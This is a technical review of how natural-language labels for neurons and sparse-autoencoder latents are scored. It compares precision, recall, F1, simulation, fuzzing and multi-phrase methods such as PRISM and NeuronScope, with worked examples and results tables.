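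The pattern recognisable among weak activations can differ from the one among strong activations. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different decile. When four came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70b found the odd one out 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Weak and strong passages therefore often look different, so a label written from the strong ones may miss the weak ones. When one strong passage was placed among weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13%, which is below guessing. One possible reason is that the strong passage was the clearest example of what all five shared.

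Quirke and colleagues tried to eliminate weak activations by training dictionaries whose latents could only be on or off. They mostly used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a network from its input. The average interpretability score rose, but some latents fired extremely often and were hard to interpret. The most frequent fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no latent in the ordinary version fired on more than a tenth.

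When the scores gave more weight to latents that fired often, the ordinary version did slightly better. A single run on a larger model, SmolLM2 1.7B, gave the opposite result, with weighted fuzzing scores of 0.80 for the on-off version and 0.66 for the ordinary one. Quirke and colleagues think the information usually carried by weak activations had moved into the latents that fired very often. If so, raising the threshold makes a label look better without simplifying the network.

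Recall by activation band gives a better basis than a fixed rule for deciding whether a label should cover weak activations. The evidence doesn't support ignoring all of them or requiring every label to cover them. If the weak activations that a label misses form a cluster, the label should cover that cluster or name it separately. Otherwise, the label can describe the stronger activations and state the threshold above which it applies, as in "Python docstrings, top seven deciles; mixed text below".

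### Why texts written from the label can't reveal a missed mode

A generation test can give a narrow label a perfect score. If a language model writes ten texts from the label "recipes", all ten may activate the invented unit, but none will be a court ruling or a weather report. The generated texts come from $L$, the set of texts that fit the label, while a missed mode lies in $A$ but outside $L$. So writing more texts improves the estimate of precision but adds no information about recall.

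This is why scores based only on generated texts fail the missing labels test that Oikarinen and colleagues designed. EleutherAI adds that a generator can miss inputs that the label does cover, for example by writing only "don't stop" for the label "the word 'stop'".

The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues has a similar limit. A language model writes new texts that imitate 15 activating passages. Ten of these are the strongest, and the other five come from a sample weighted towards strong activations. If a mode is absent from those 15, the new texts are unlikely to include it. The latent could then have perfect sensitivity even if half of its activations came from inputs missing from the test.

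Random control texts could include a missed mode by chance, but this is unlikely if the unit rarely fires. If a unit is active on one passage in a thousand, 1,000 random texts would contain about one activation from all its modes combined. Sampling from recorded activations is much more efficient, because every passage activates the unit and any of them may fall outside the label.

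## Can a single score catch both errors?

Published labels usually come with one score instead of separate figures for precision and recall. The formula and the test inputs determine whether that score falls both when a label is too broad and when it is too narrow.

### What simulation, detection and fuzzing overlook

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation, giving GPT-4 only ten excerpts per neuron, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

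Huang and colleagues use a small example to explain why a label with a high score can still be too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them well. It fails only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share $n$ of all excerpts does, the chance that at least one of the five does is

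$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of the years it names don't activate the neuron.

Simulation can still detect that a label is too broad when the counterexamples are in the same excerpts. With the label "numbers", GPT-4 would also predict activity on any other number in the same excerpt as "2000". EleutherAI describes simulation as biased toward recall, but simulation mostly measures recall for the strongest activations. A pattern that activates the unit only weakly is unlikely to appear in the ten excerpts, so simulation can also miss that a label is too narrow.

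| Test | Inactive cases in the test | Error it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| simulation | other tokens in the strongest excerpts, and a few random excerpts | too broad; also too narrow for weak activations |
| detection | random inactive passages | too broad, if few passages fit the label |
| fuzzing | wrongly marked tokens in active passages | too broad, if the label leaves out a condition on the context |

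Detection and fuzzing can both show that a label is too narrow if the active passages cover the whole activation range. They are also cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70b costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are weak evidence about precision, because the top rating meant that a label described the active tokens in a passage, and "the word 'stop'" does that for every passage that activates the "stop" unit.

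Fuzzing also has a problem if the marks give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia. A rule that ignored the label and checked only whether the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on incorrect items) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. The rule probably works because the stored passages are cropped around an active token.

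This doesn't prove that the language models used the same cue. In a simulation test on passages without the cue, the average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels carried information. But a high fuzzing score on the stored items is poor evidence for a label when a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher.

### High-scoring labels retested

Huang and colleagues tested how much a high simulation score was worth in 2023. About 1,700 of the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, or the top 0.6%, had scored at least 0.8. They drew 300 of these at random and measured the two errors separately:

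- For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. The researchers recorded which ones activated the neuron.
- For recall, they searched a large text collection for tokens that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 then judged whether those tokens fit the label.

They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed faulty or ambiguous ones.

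In these measurements, precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels were informative, though far from exact. For example, one label named the word "most" and words related to comparison, but its neuron fired in "for most people" and not in "the most talented artist".

The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. This is partly expected, because all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The low recall also has a methodological cause, since Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while simulation concentrates on the strongest ones. The precision figure is harder to attribute to the method.

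Combining neurons with similar labels worked only slightly better than combining random ones. A simple classifier trained on the activations of 16 similarly labeled neurons reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one trained on 16 random neurons.

Some labels were too vague to score without first choosing an interpretation. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If "specifically" restricts the label to periods, a neuron that ignores question marks doesn't count against it. If the word only introduces the main example, the label also covers question marks and is too broad for that neuron. More than 30% of all GPT-4 labels contained "related to", which is just as unclear about what the label covers.

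Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. In one example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is". They replace a neuron's activation with the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

They applied this test to groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. They selected neurons by the scores of their labels, by how well their measured activity matched the concept, or at random. Selection by label score did about as well as random selection, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Selection by measured activity did far better than either. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

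A failure in this test doesn't show that a label is too broad or too narrow, because a neuron can fire on exactly the inputs its label describes and still have little effect on the output. Selecting neurons by measured activity succeeded, which suggests that the labels were part of the problem, though this method had the advantage of using activations from the test inputs themselves.

These results apply to GPT-4's labels for neurons in an old model. The flaw in the simulation score comes from the choice of excerpts, so it doesn't depend on the model.

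### Two sanity tests for a score

A useful score should fall when someone replaces a correct label with one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this requirement, which their "pet" example illustrates, into two tests. Both start from the list of inputs that fit a unit's correct label:

- The missing labels test removes a random half of the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
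- The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if this share exceeded 90% in both tests, for real units and for simulated ideal ones. The real units came from eight settings, including image classifiers, a model trained to recognise features of birds, and the next-token outputs of GPT-2. The ideal units fired exactly when their concept was present, and the concepts ranged in frequency from about half of all inputs to one in ten thousand.

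They tested 18 metrics in total. Several need a definition:

- AUC is the chance that an active input fits the label better than an inactive one does, with ties counting as half.
- Inverse AUC is the chance that an input that fits the label activates the unit more strongly than one that doesn't fit.
- Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the label minus its average on all others.
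- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff for fitting the label changes.

In the "top-and-random" version of correlation, half of the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations and half were random, much as in simulation. The table gives the percentage of units for which each score fell:

| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, ideal | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, ideal | Result |
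|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | overlooks broad labels |
| balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60 | overlooks broad labels |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 | overlooks broad labels |
| correlation, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | overlooks broad labels |
| precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | overlooks narrow labels |
| inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 100 | 100 | overlooks narrow labels |
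| mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 | overlooks narrow labels |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | passes |
| correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | passes |

Recall can't fall when a label is widened to cover more inputs. When a label loses a random half of its inputs, its precision stays the same on average, and for real units it fell about half the time.

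The two correlation rows use the same formula. It passes with uniform sampling but fails to detect overly broad labels with top-and-random sampling, because the sample contains so few of the inputs on which such labels are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as the reason Huang and colleagues found low F1 among labels with high simulation scores.

### Rarity is the main cause

The failures mostly come from units that rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of a million inputs, or 0.1%. A broad label fits 10,000 inputs, including all 1,000. A narrow label fits only 100 of the 1,000 and nothing else. If the unit's activation is always 0 or 1, the scores are:

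| Metric | Ten times too broad | Ten times too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| balanced accuracy or AUC | 0.995 | 0.55 |
| inverse AUC | 0.55 | over 0.999 |
| mean activation difference | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| precision | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| recall | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IoU or AUPRC | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| correlation | 0.31 | 0.32 |

An exact label would score 1 on every row. The broad label has a balanced accuracy of 0.995 because it applies to all the active inputs and only 9,000 of the 999,000 inactive ones, or 0.9%. But those 9,000 errors outnumber the 1,000 active inputs nine to one, so its precision is 0.1.

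Oikarinen and colleagues derive the general rule for an ideal unit that fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs. When the label doubles in size,

$$\text{balanced accuracy falls by } \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} \qquad F_1 \text{ falls by } \frac{1}{3}$$

At $\gamma = 0.1$, balanced accuracy falls by a noticeable 0.056. At $\gamma = 0.001$, it falls by only 0.0005, while F1 falls by as much as before. Most of the SAE latents that Paulo and colleagues studied are at least that rare.

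Detection accuracy has this weakness when half the passages are active and the rest are random inactive ones, because it then estimates balanced accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports detection as an AUC, which equals balanced accuracy when the answers are yes or no.

Calculating F1 from the same passages doesn't solve the problem. A sample of 100 active and 100 random inactive inputs would contain, on average, 0.9 inputs that wrongly fit the broad label, so the measured F1 would be about 0.99 instead of 0.18. F1 passes the tests only when the sample reflects how often the unit fires, or when someone corrects for the difference. If $r$ is the label's recall and $f$ is the share of inactive inputs that fit the label, the corrected precision is

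$$\text{precision} = \frac{\gamma r}{\gamma r + (1-\gamma) f}$$

With $\gamma = 0.001$, $r = 1$ and $f = 0.009$, this gives the right answer of 0.1. But 100 inactive inputs are far too few to estimate $f$. About 40% of samples that size would contain no counterexample and give an estimated precision of 1, and about 37% would contain exactly one and give 0.09. Hard negatives supply more counterexamples, but they come from a selected part of the data, so the tester also needs to know how common that part is.

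Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a method similar to Huang and colleagues'. It estimates recall by having people or a language model judge inputs that activate the unit, estimates precision from newly written inputs, and combines the two as F1. This avoids labelling a huge random sample, but the precision estimate is limited by the quality of the new inputs.

### Ranking labels for units of known function

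A score could pass both sanity tests and still be bad at choosing between labels. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation on units whose correct labels they knew, such as the output neuron for one class in an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

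The table shows the average over ten settings, as well as two settings from the same image classifier. The first has 1,000 output neurons for single classes. The second adds 400 units for broader categories, along with their labels.

| Metric used to rank labels | Average of ten settings | Single classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| correlation, uniform sampling | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
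| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| inverse AUC | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| mean activation difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

When the candidate labels are all single classes, even recall ranks them almost perfectly, because the wrong labels are all clearly different from the right one. When the candidates also include broader categories, recall can't separate a dog breed from "dog" or "animal", and its score falls to 0.08. A score can therefore look reliable just because nobody tested it on labels that were nearly right.

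Precision remains surprisingly good, possibly because only 400 of the 1,400 units represent broader categories, and the other 1,000 have few narrower labels that could be confused with their own.

Correlation has an advantage over F1 because it uses the strength of each activation and needs no threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that most units in this evaluation are outputs or units trained to detect a given concept. Hidden neurons and SAE latents may behave differently, so the ranking of metrics is less certain than the results of the sanity tests.

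### What a pass doesn't guarantee

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement. A metric that averages above 90% can still do poorly in one setting. For the output neurons of a scene classifier, F1 fell in only 56.8% of missing labels tests, compared with 99.1% for correlation. A strict activation threshold may be the cause. If the label fits far more inputs than count as active, removing it from half of the inputs it fits barely changes F1, which can then rise or fall by chance.

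The sanity tests also use random errors, while real labels tend to be wrong in systematic ways. To see if this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with related categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They used the smallest category containing each class as its overly broad label, and the largest subclass of each broader category as its overly narrow label.

F1 fell for 99.8% of units with the real broader labels and for 91.8% with the real narrower ones. Recall never fell for the broader labels. AUC fell for 52.1% of units, compared with 17.5% for random additions, but it still failed. The improvement was probably because many of the real categories were more than twice as large as the class. These results support the use of random errors, but the check covered only one image model and a tidy hierarchy of objects. It didn't cover labels that leave out a condition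 such as "after 'don't'".

The test also requires only that the score fall, however slightly. When absorption affects 5% of a latent's inputs, for example, the score falls from 1 to 0.97. That is more than enough to pass, but a reader comparing labels might ignore it.

F1 also treats the two errors as equally bad. The broad and narrow labels for the rare unit both score 0.18, although one names ten times too many inputs and the other misses nine in ten. A weighted version lets the user choose:

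$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Setting $\beta = 2$ gives more weight to recall, so the broad label scores 0.36 and the narrow one 0.12. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ swaps the two scores. Neither weight is right for every purpose, so a published F1 is more useful when reported with precision and recall.

Paulo and Belrose point out that scores based on a one-sentence label mix the quality of the label with how interpretable the latent is. A low score may therefore come from a latent that is hard to interpret rather than from a bad label.

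### FADE: four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four separate scores for each label:

| Score | How it works | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| clarity | compare activations on texts written from the label with those on random natural texts | the label is too broad or wrong |
| responsiveness | have a language model rate natural passages for the concept, then compare activations on those with and without it | the concept doesn't separate strong from weak activations |
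| purity | using the same ratings, measure whether the strongest activations are all on passages with the concept | the label is too narrow, or the unit has other modes |
| faithfulness | change the unit's activation and see whether the concept becomes more common in the model's output | the unit has little effect on that concept in the output |

Clarity is twice the inverse AUC minus one, ignoring the sign. If the unit is either on or off and ties count as half, clarity equals the share of label-based texts that activate it minus the share of random texts that do. For a rare latent, clarity is close to label precision on the generated texts. Purity is an average of precision over all activation thresholds, but Puri and colleagues treat the unit as the detector, so their precision corresponds to label recall. Faithfulness concerns outputs, so it can't show whether a label describes the activating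 inputs.

Separate scores help locate the error. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages that activated the latent contained the word. Clarity was low because texts about belts in general didn't activate it. Another latent had low purity even though its label captured its main concept, which Puri and colleagues take as a sign of several modes.

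Puri and colleagues also tested labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from an explainer trained to produce high simulation scores. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. Compared with all the sampled labels, the top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. This suggests that training an explainer on one score can leave the errors that score misses uncorrected. New labels they wrote for the same units had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity.

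They then compared neurons in Gemma-2-2b with latents from two SAE sizes, using about 1,000 randomly chosen units from a single layer in each case:

| Units and source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| neurons, labels by Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 16,000 latents, labels by Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 latents, labels by Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
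| 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65,000 latents, Neuronpedia labels | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The latents in the smaller SAE had higher purity than the neurons but lower clarity. With either set of labels, clarity fell more than purity in the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues suggest that finer concepts are harder for the explainer to describe exactly. If feature splitting makes labels too broad, clarity should fall in this way, but latents that fire unreliably would also lower it.

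Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that SAEs with more latents had higher scores on their tests. They studied different models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but both results could hold for the same latents. As a latent becomes more selective, a broad label can still fit the texts that activate it and almost no random text, which keeps detection high. But fewer of the texts written from that label activate the latent.

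Puri and colleagues consider their four metrics necessary and sufficient, but all four can miss some errors. Clarity, like any generation test, scores a label too highly if the language model happens to write only texts that activate the unit. Responsiveness and purity leave out passages that only partly express the concept, where the boundary of a label is most in doubt. These passages are also the hardest to rate. GPT-4o mini, the model they used for most ratings, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of passages without the concept and 79% of those that clearly expressed it, but on only 45% of the partial cases.

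## Do several phrases describe a unit better than one?

PRISM and *NeuronScope* automatically write several phrases for a unit, to cover modes that a single label can miss. The phrases are informative about the units, but neither study shows that a set of phrases describes a unit better than one good label does.

### How PRISM arrives at five phrases

Kopf and colleagues run 512-token excerpts of web text through a model and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. They then take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%, spaced evenly by percentile. This sample is more varied than the 1,000 strongest excerpts, but it leaves out whatever activates the unit in the other 99%.

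A text-embedding model then converts each excerpt into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest of five centres and moving each centre to the average of its cluster. The clusters depend only on the text of the excerpts, because the embedding model doesn't receive the activations. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a phrase for each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts, in which the most active tokens are marked.

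Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 units in each of four models. They scored each phrase by AUC, the comparison with random texts that they adapted from *CoSy* (2024). The single-phrase labels for GPT-2 XL came from Bills and colleagues, and those for the other models came from Output-Centric, a method that uses a unit's effect on the model's output.

| Units | Best of five phrases | Average of five phrases | Single phrase |
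|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best PRISM phrase clearly beats the single phrase for neurons, but not for SAE latents. The average PRISM phrase is never much better than the single phrase.

Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than latents, but the low scores for latents may come from the AUC formula in their paper, which gives no credit for ties. Suppose a latent fires on 40% of the texts written from a phrase and on no random texts. Its AUC is 0.70 if ties count as half, but 0.40 if they count as zero. If the code follows the printed formula, latents that are inactive on most texts get low scores even when their phrases are informative.

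### The advantage of five attempts

Picking the best of five phrases raises the score even when the phrases are wrong. Kopf and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 XL with two controls. In one, they gave each neuron five phrases written for other neurons. In the other, they had Gemini write phrases for clusters of random sentences.

| Phrases | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| written for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
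| written for other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The best of five phrases from other neurons scores 0.65, about the same as a single label written for the right neuron (0.64), so it is unfair to compare PRISM's 0.85 with the single label's score. The fair comparison for 0.85 is with the 0.65 from other neurons' phrases, and it shows that PRISM's phrases are informative. A typical PRISM phrase also scores 0.65, which makes it about as good as a typical single label.

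A better test would also give the single-phrase method five attempts, then choose the best phrase using one set of texts and score it on another.

Kopf and colleagues also produced phrases from other parts of the activation range. Phrases from the lowest quarter had a best score of 0.69 and an average of 0.53, close to the random controls. PRISM's results for the top 1% are therefore weak evidence about whether several phrases can describe weaker activations.

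### NeuronScope: split, group and rewrite

*NeuronScope* works on explanations instead of excerpts:

1. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes several broad explanations.
2. GPT-4o splits these into sentences that each state one condition.
3. A clustering method called HDBSCAN groups sentences with similar meanings. The sentence nearest the centre of each group represents it.
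4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative sentence up to five times, producing eight candidates each time. A fine-tuned Llama model predicts activations from each candidate, and the one whose predictions correlate best with the real activations wins.

The study covers the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. The ranges below are across layers:

| Model | Phrases per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
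|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. If the final scores used the same texts as the selection, part of that gain comes from picking, out of up to 40 candidates, one that scored well on those texts partly by chance. The baseline is the same pipeline without the last step, so the comparison shows that rewriting helps, but not that several phrases are better than one.

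An appendix to *NeuronScope* compares its phrases with single descriptions from an earlier project, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, but gives no scores. For one Llama neuron, the earlier description lists eight US cities, including Rolla, Corvallis and Orono, that often appear near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* gives three phrases for the same neuron, covering the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town or city in the world.

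The third phrase includes everything the first two cover, so together they cover no more than "names of towns" and don't describe three modes. All eight cities have universities, and "US college towns" might be a better label than any of the three.

### Scoring the phrases together

Let $L_1, \dots, L_k$ be the sets of inputs that fit each of a unit's $k$ phrases, and $L = L_1 \cup \dots \cup L_k$ the inputs that fit at least one. With $A$ as the inputs that activate the unit, the two measures for the whole set are

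$$\text{joint precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|} \qquad \text{joint recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}$$

Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope reports precision and recall. PRISM tests each phrase on texts written from that phrase, so its test can't reveal a pattern the unit responds to that all five phrases miss. NeuronScope sets out to score each phrase on its own group of activating texts, so activity on texts outside those groups wouldn't affect the scores.

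Averaging the scores of separate phrases can even rank sets of phrases in the wrong order. The table gives an example, using the invented unit that fires on 500 recipes, 300 court rulings and 200 weather reports out of a million passages. Each correlation is calculated over all the passages, assuming that the unit is either on or off.

| Phrases | Average correlation | Average AUC | Joint precision | Joint recall |
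|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipes; court rulings; weather reports | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| three wordings of "recipes" | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| recipes; court rulings; documents with a standard layout | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The first set is exact, but the second has a higher average correlation because it repeats the largest mode. AUC can't distinguish those two sets. In the third set, one broad phrase lowers joint precision to 0.10 even though the other two phrases are exact. The best single AUC is 1.00 in every row.

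A condition can also be lost before the final set of phrases is produced. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, one of *NeuronScope*'s raw explanations was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". After splitting, two sentences described this condition, but none of the six final phrases mentions it. HDBSCAN can leave items ungrouped, which may be how the condition was lost. If it was a real mode, losing it would lower joint recall without changing the six phrases' individual scores.

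A joint test needs only small changes to the usual ones:

1. For recall, sample active inputs from the whole activation range and count an input as covered if it fits any phrase.
2. For precision, sample ordinary inputs that fit at least one phrase, count each input once, and measure how many activate the unit.
3. Remove the phrases one at a time and recalculate. A phrase whose removal changes nothing is redundant. If two phrases duplicate each other, remove only one.
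4. Repeat the test with a single label of the same total length, and with a set of phrases from another unit.

The sample for the second step has to reflect how common the inputs are. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives an example with latents that cover all words starting with a given letter and other words too. On a sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56, because balanced samples don't penalise broad descriptions. Adding phrases makes a description broader, so a balanced sample would favour longer sets of phrases.

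### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons in image networks with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They started from 1,105 annotated concepts, repeatedly extended the ten best formulas by one concept, and scored each whole formula by IoU. IoU falls with both false positives and false negatives, so it reflects precision and recall together.

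One neuron's single-concept label, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields and railings raised the IoU to 0.17. Such a formula can express both the different concepts that activate a polysemantic unit and the exceptions that absorption creates.

Across 512 neurons, average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, but an IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18. The measure is strict, since it compares image regions pixel by pixel and counts only the top 0.5% of activations. Even so, the longer descriptions left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

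Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of these neurons and judged 31% to be polysemantic. Among the 88 they considered meaningful, 28 had formulas whose terms seemed unrelated in meaning. For example, one neuron detects vertical rails, which the dataset did not annotate, and its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A list of concepts can therefore stand in for a single concept missing from the vocabulary.

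La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to weaker activations by dividing a neuron's activations into ranges and searching for a formula for each. Their "activation coverage" is the label's recall within a range, and their "detection accuracy" is its precision. An input that fits the formula but activates the neuron at a strength outside the range lowers the precision.

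They also warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. A search that allows up to ten concepts includes every shorter formula, so its best possible score on the same data can't be lower than a shorter formula's. Testing the chosen formula on new images would show how much of the gain is real. The step-by-step search can also miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this with a different search.

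### Why the number of concepts depends on the method

PRISM gives every unit five phrases, even a unit with only one mode, which unit 3815 may be. The number of phrases therefore does not show how many concepts a unit responds to.

*NeuronScope* lets the number vary, but it counts groups of sentences written by GPT-4o. A wordier explainer, a different embedding model or a different minimum group size (two sentences in this study) could produce more groups for the same neuron. The higher count for Llama may therefore come from its neurons or from the explanations GPT-4o wrote for them. The study also chose very active neurons, so its counts are a poor estimate for ordinary ones.

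Counting the concepts a neuron represents can take a lot of judgement. *NeuronScope* found three groups of inputs for one Llama neuron: deliberately altered spellings, irregular combinations of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. A person could reasonably call all of these "unusual spellings" and count one concept.

Other measures avoid counting and estimate how far apart the clusters are. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, convert a neuron's most activating image patches into vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. They split the patches into two clusters and add up the vectors in each, giving $v_1$ and $v_2$. The score is

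$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(v_1, v_2)$$

The score is near 0 when the clusters are alike. In user studies with more than 200 participants, the computed interpretability measures correlated above 0.74 with human judgements. This supports using the score to summarise how varied the patches look to people. The correlation doesn't show whether two is the right number of clusters, and the score has no baseline for how far apart two clusters would be by chance.

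Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity against a chance baseline. They group the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separates the patches best. Their index is the product of three scores: how well the clusters separate, how closely they match the image classes, and how clearly CLIP can name them. They calibrate each score against randomised data so that 0.5 means no better than chance. A neuron at chance on all three would have an index of 0.125.

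The index was higher in a later layer of the image network ResNet-50 than in an earlier one, and most neurons had two or three clusters. There are good reasons to doubt the calibration:

- The baseline for cluster separation rotates all the patch vectors together. Rotation preserves distances, as Gupta and Kumar themselves note, so it should leave the clusters unchanged and give every neuron a score near 0.5. They nevertheless report that this score separates later-layer neurons from the baseline perfectly. Either the code used a different baseline, or tiny numerical differences produced the result.
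- The baseline for image classes shuffles the cluster assignments. But CLIP would probably group almost any mixed set of images partly by class, whether or not a neuron had selected them. Running the whole procedure on random patches would be a better control, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues tested random directions in BERT.

The rankings were also unstable. Neuron rankings based on 40 patches correlated at only about 0.42 with those based on 50, and naming scores correlated at 0.21 with the original scores when a different text model named the clusters.

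For ten neurons with a high index, Gupta and Kumar then replaced the strongest patch in an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. If both clusters were equally strong modes, either patch should keep the neuron active. The drop hardly supports two equal modes, though the second cluster could be a weaker one.

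| Method | What it clusters | Number of clusters | Comparison with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopf and colleagues | text excerpts | always five | phrases assigned at random |
| *NeuronScope* | explanation sentences | varies | none reported |
| Dreyer and colleagues | image patches | always two | none in the score |
| Gupta and Kumar | image patches | two to five | three baselines, at least one doubtful |

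Calling a unit polysemantic requires comparing its phrases with five phrases for a unit that has one mode. PRISM instead compares them with random phrases, which show how dissimilar unrelated phrases are. For Llama neurons, PRISM's phrases were often almost as dissimilar as random ones. Kopf and colleagues take this as a sign of diverse concepts, but those phrases also had an average AUC of 0.52, and phrases that have little to do with a neuron would look just as diverse.

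### What extra phrases cost the reader

Several phrases take longer to read than one and can be harder to understand. The six final phrases for neuron 8893 total nearly 150 words, and three of them are about the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in code. One of those three also mentions double curly brackets, probably because GPT-4o mistook the marks that the pipeline put around active tokens for part of the code.

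Extra phrases also affect search. Suppose someone searches the labels of 10,000 units, and each phrase has a 0.1% chance of falsely matching the query. One phrase per unit gives about 10 false matches, while five give about 50. But a search for "court rulings" would find the invented unit only if its label mentioned them.

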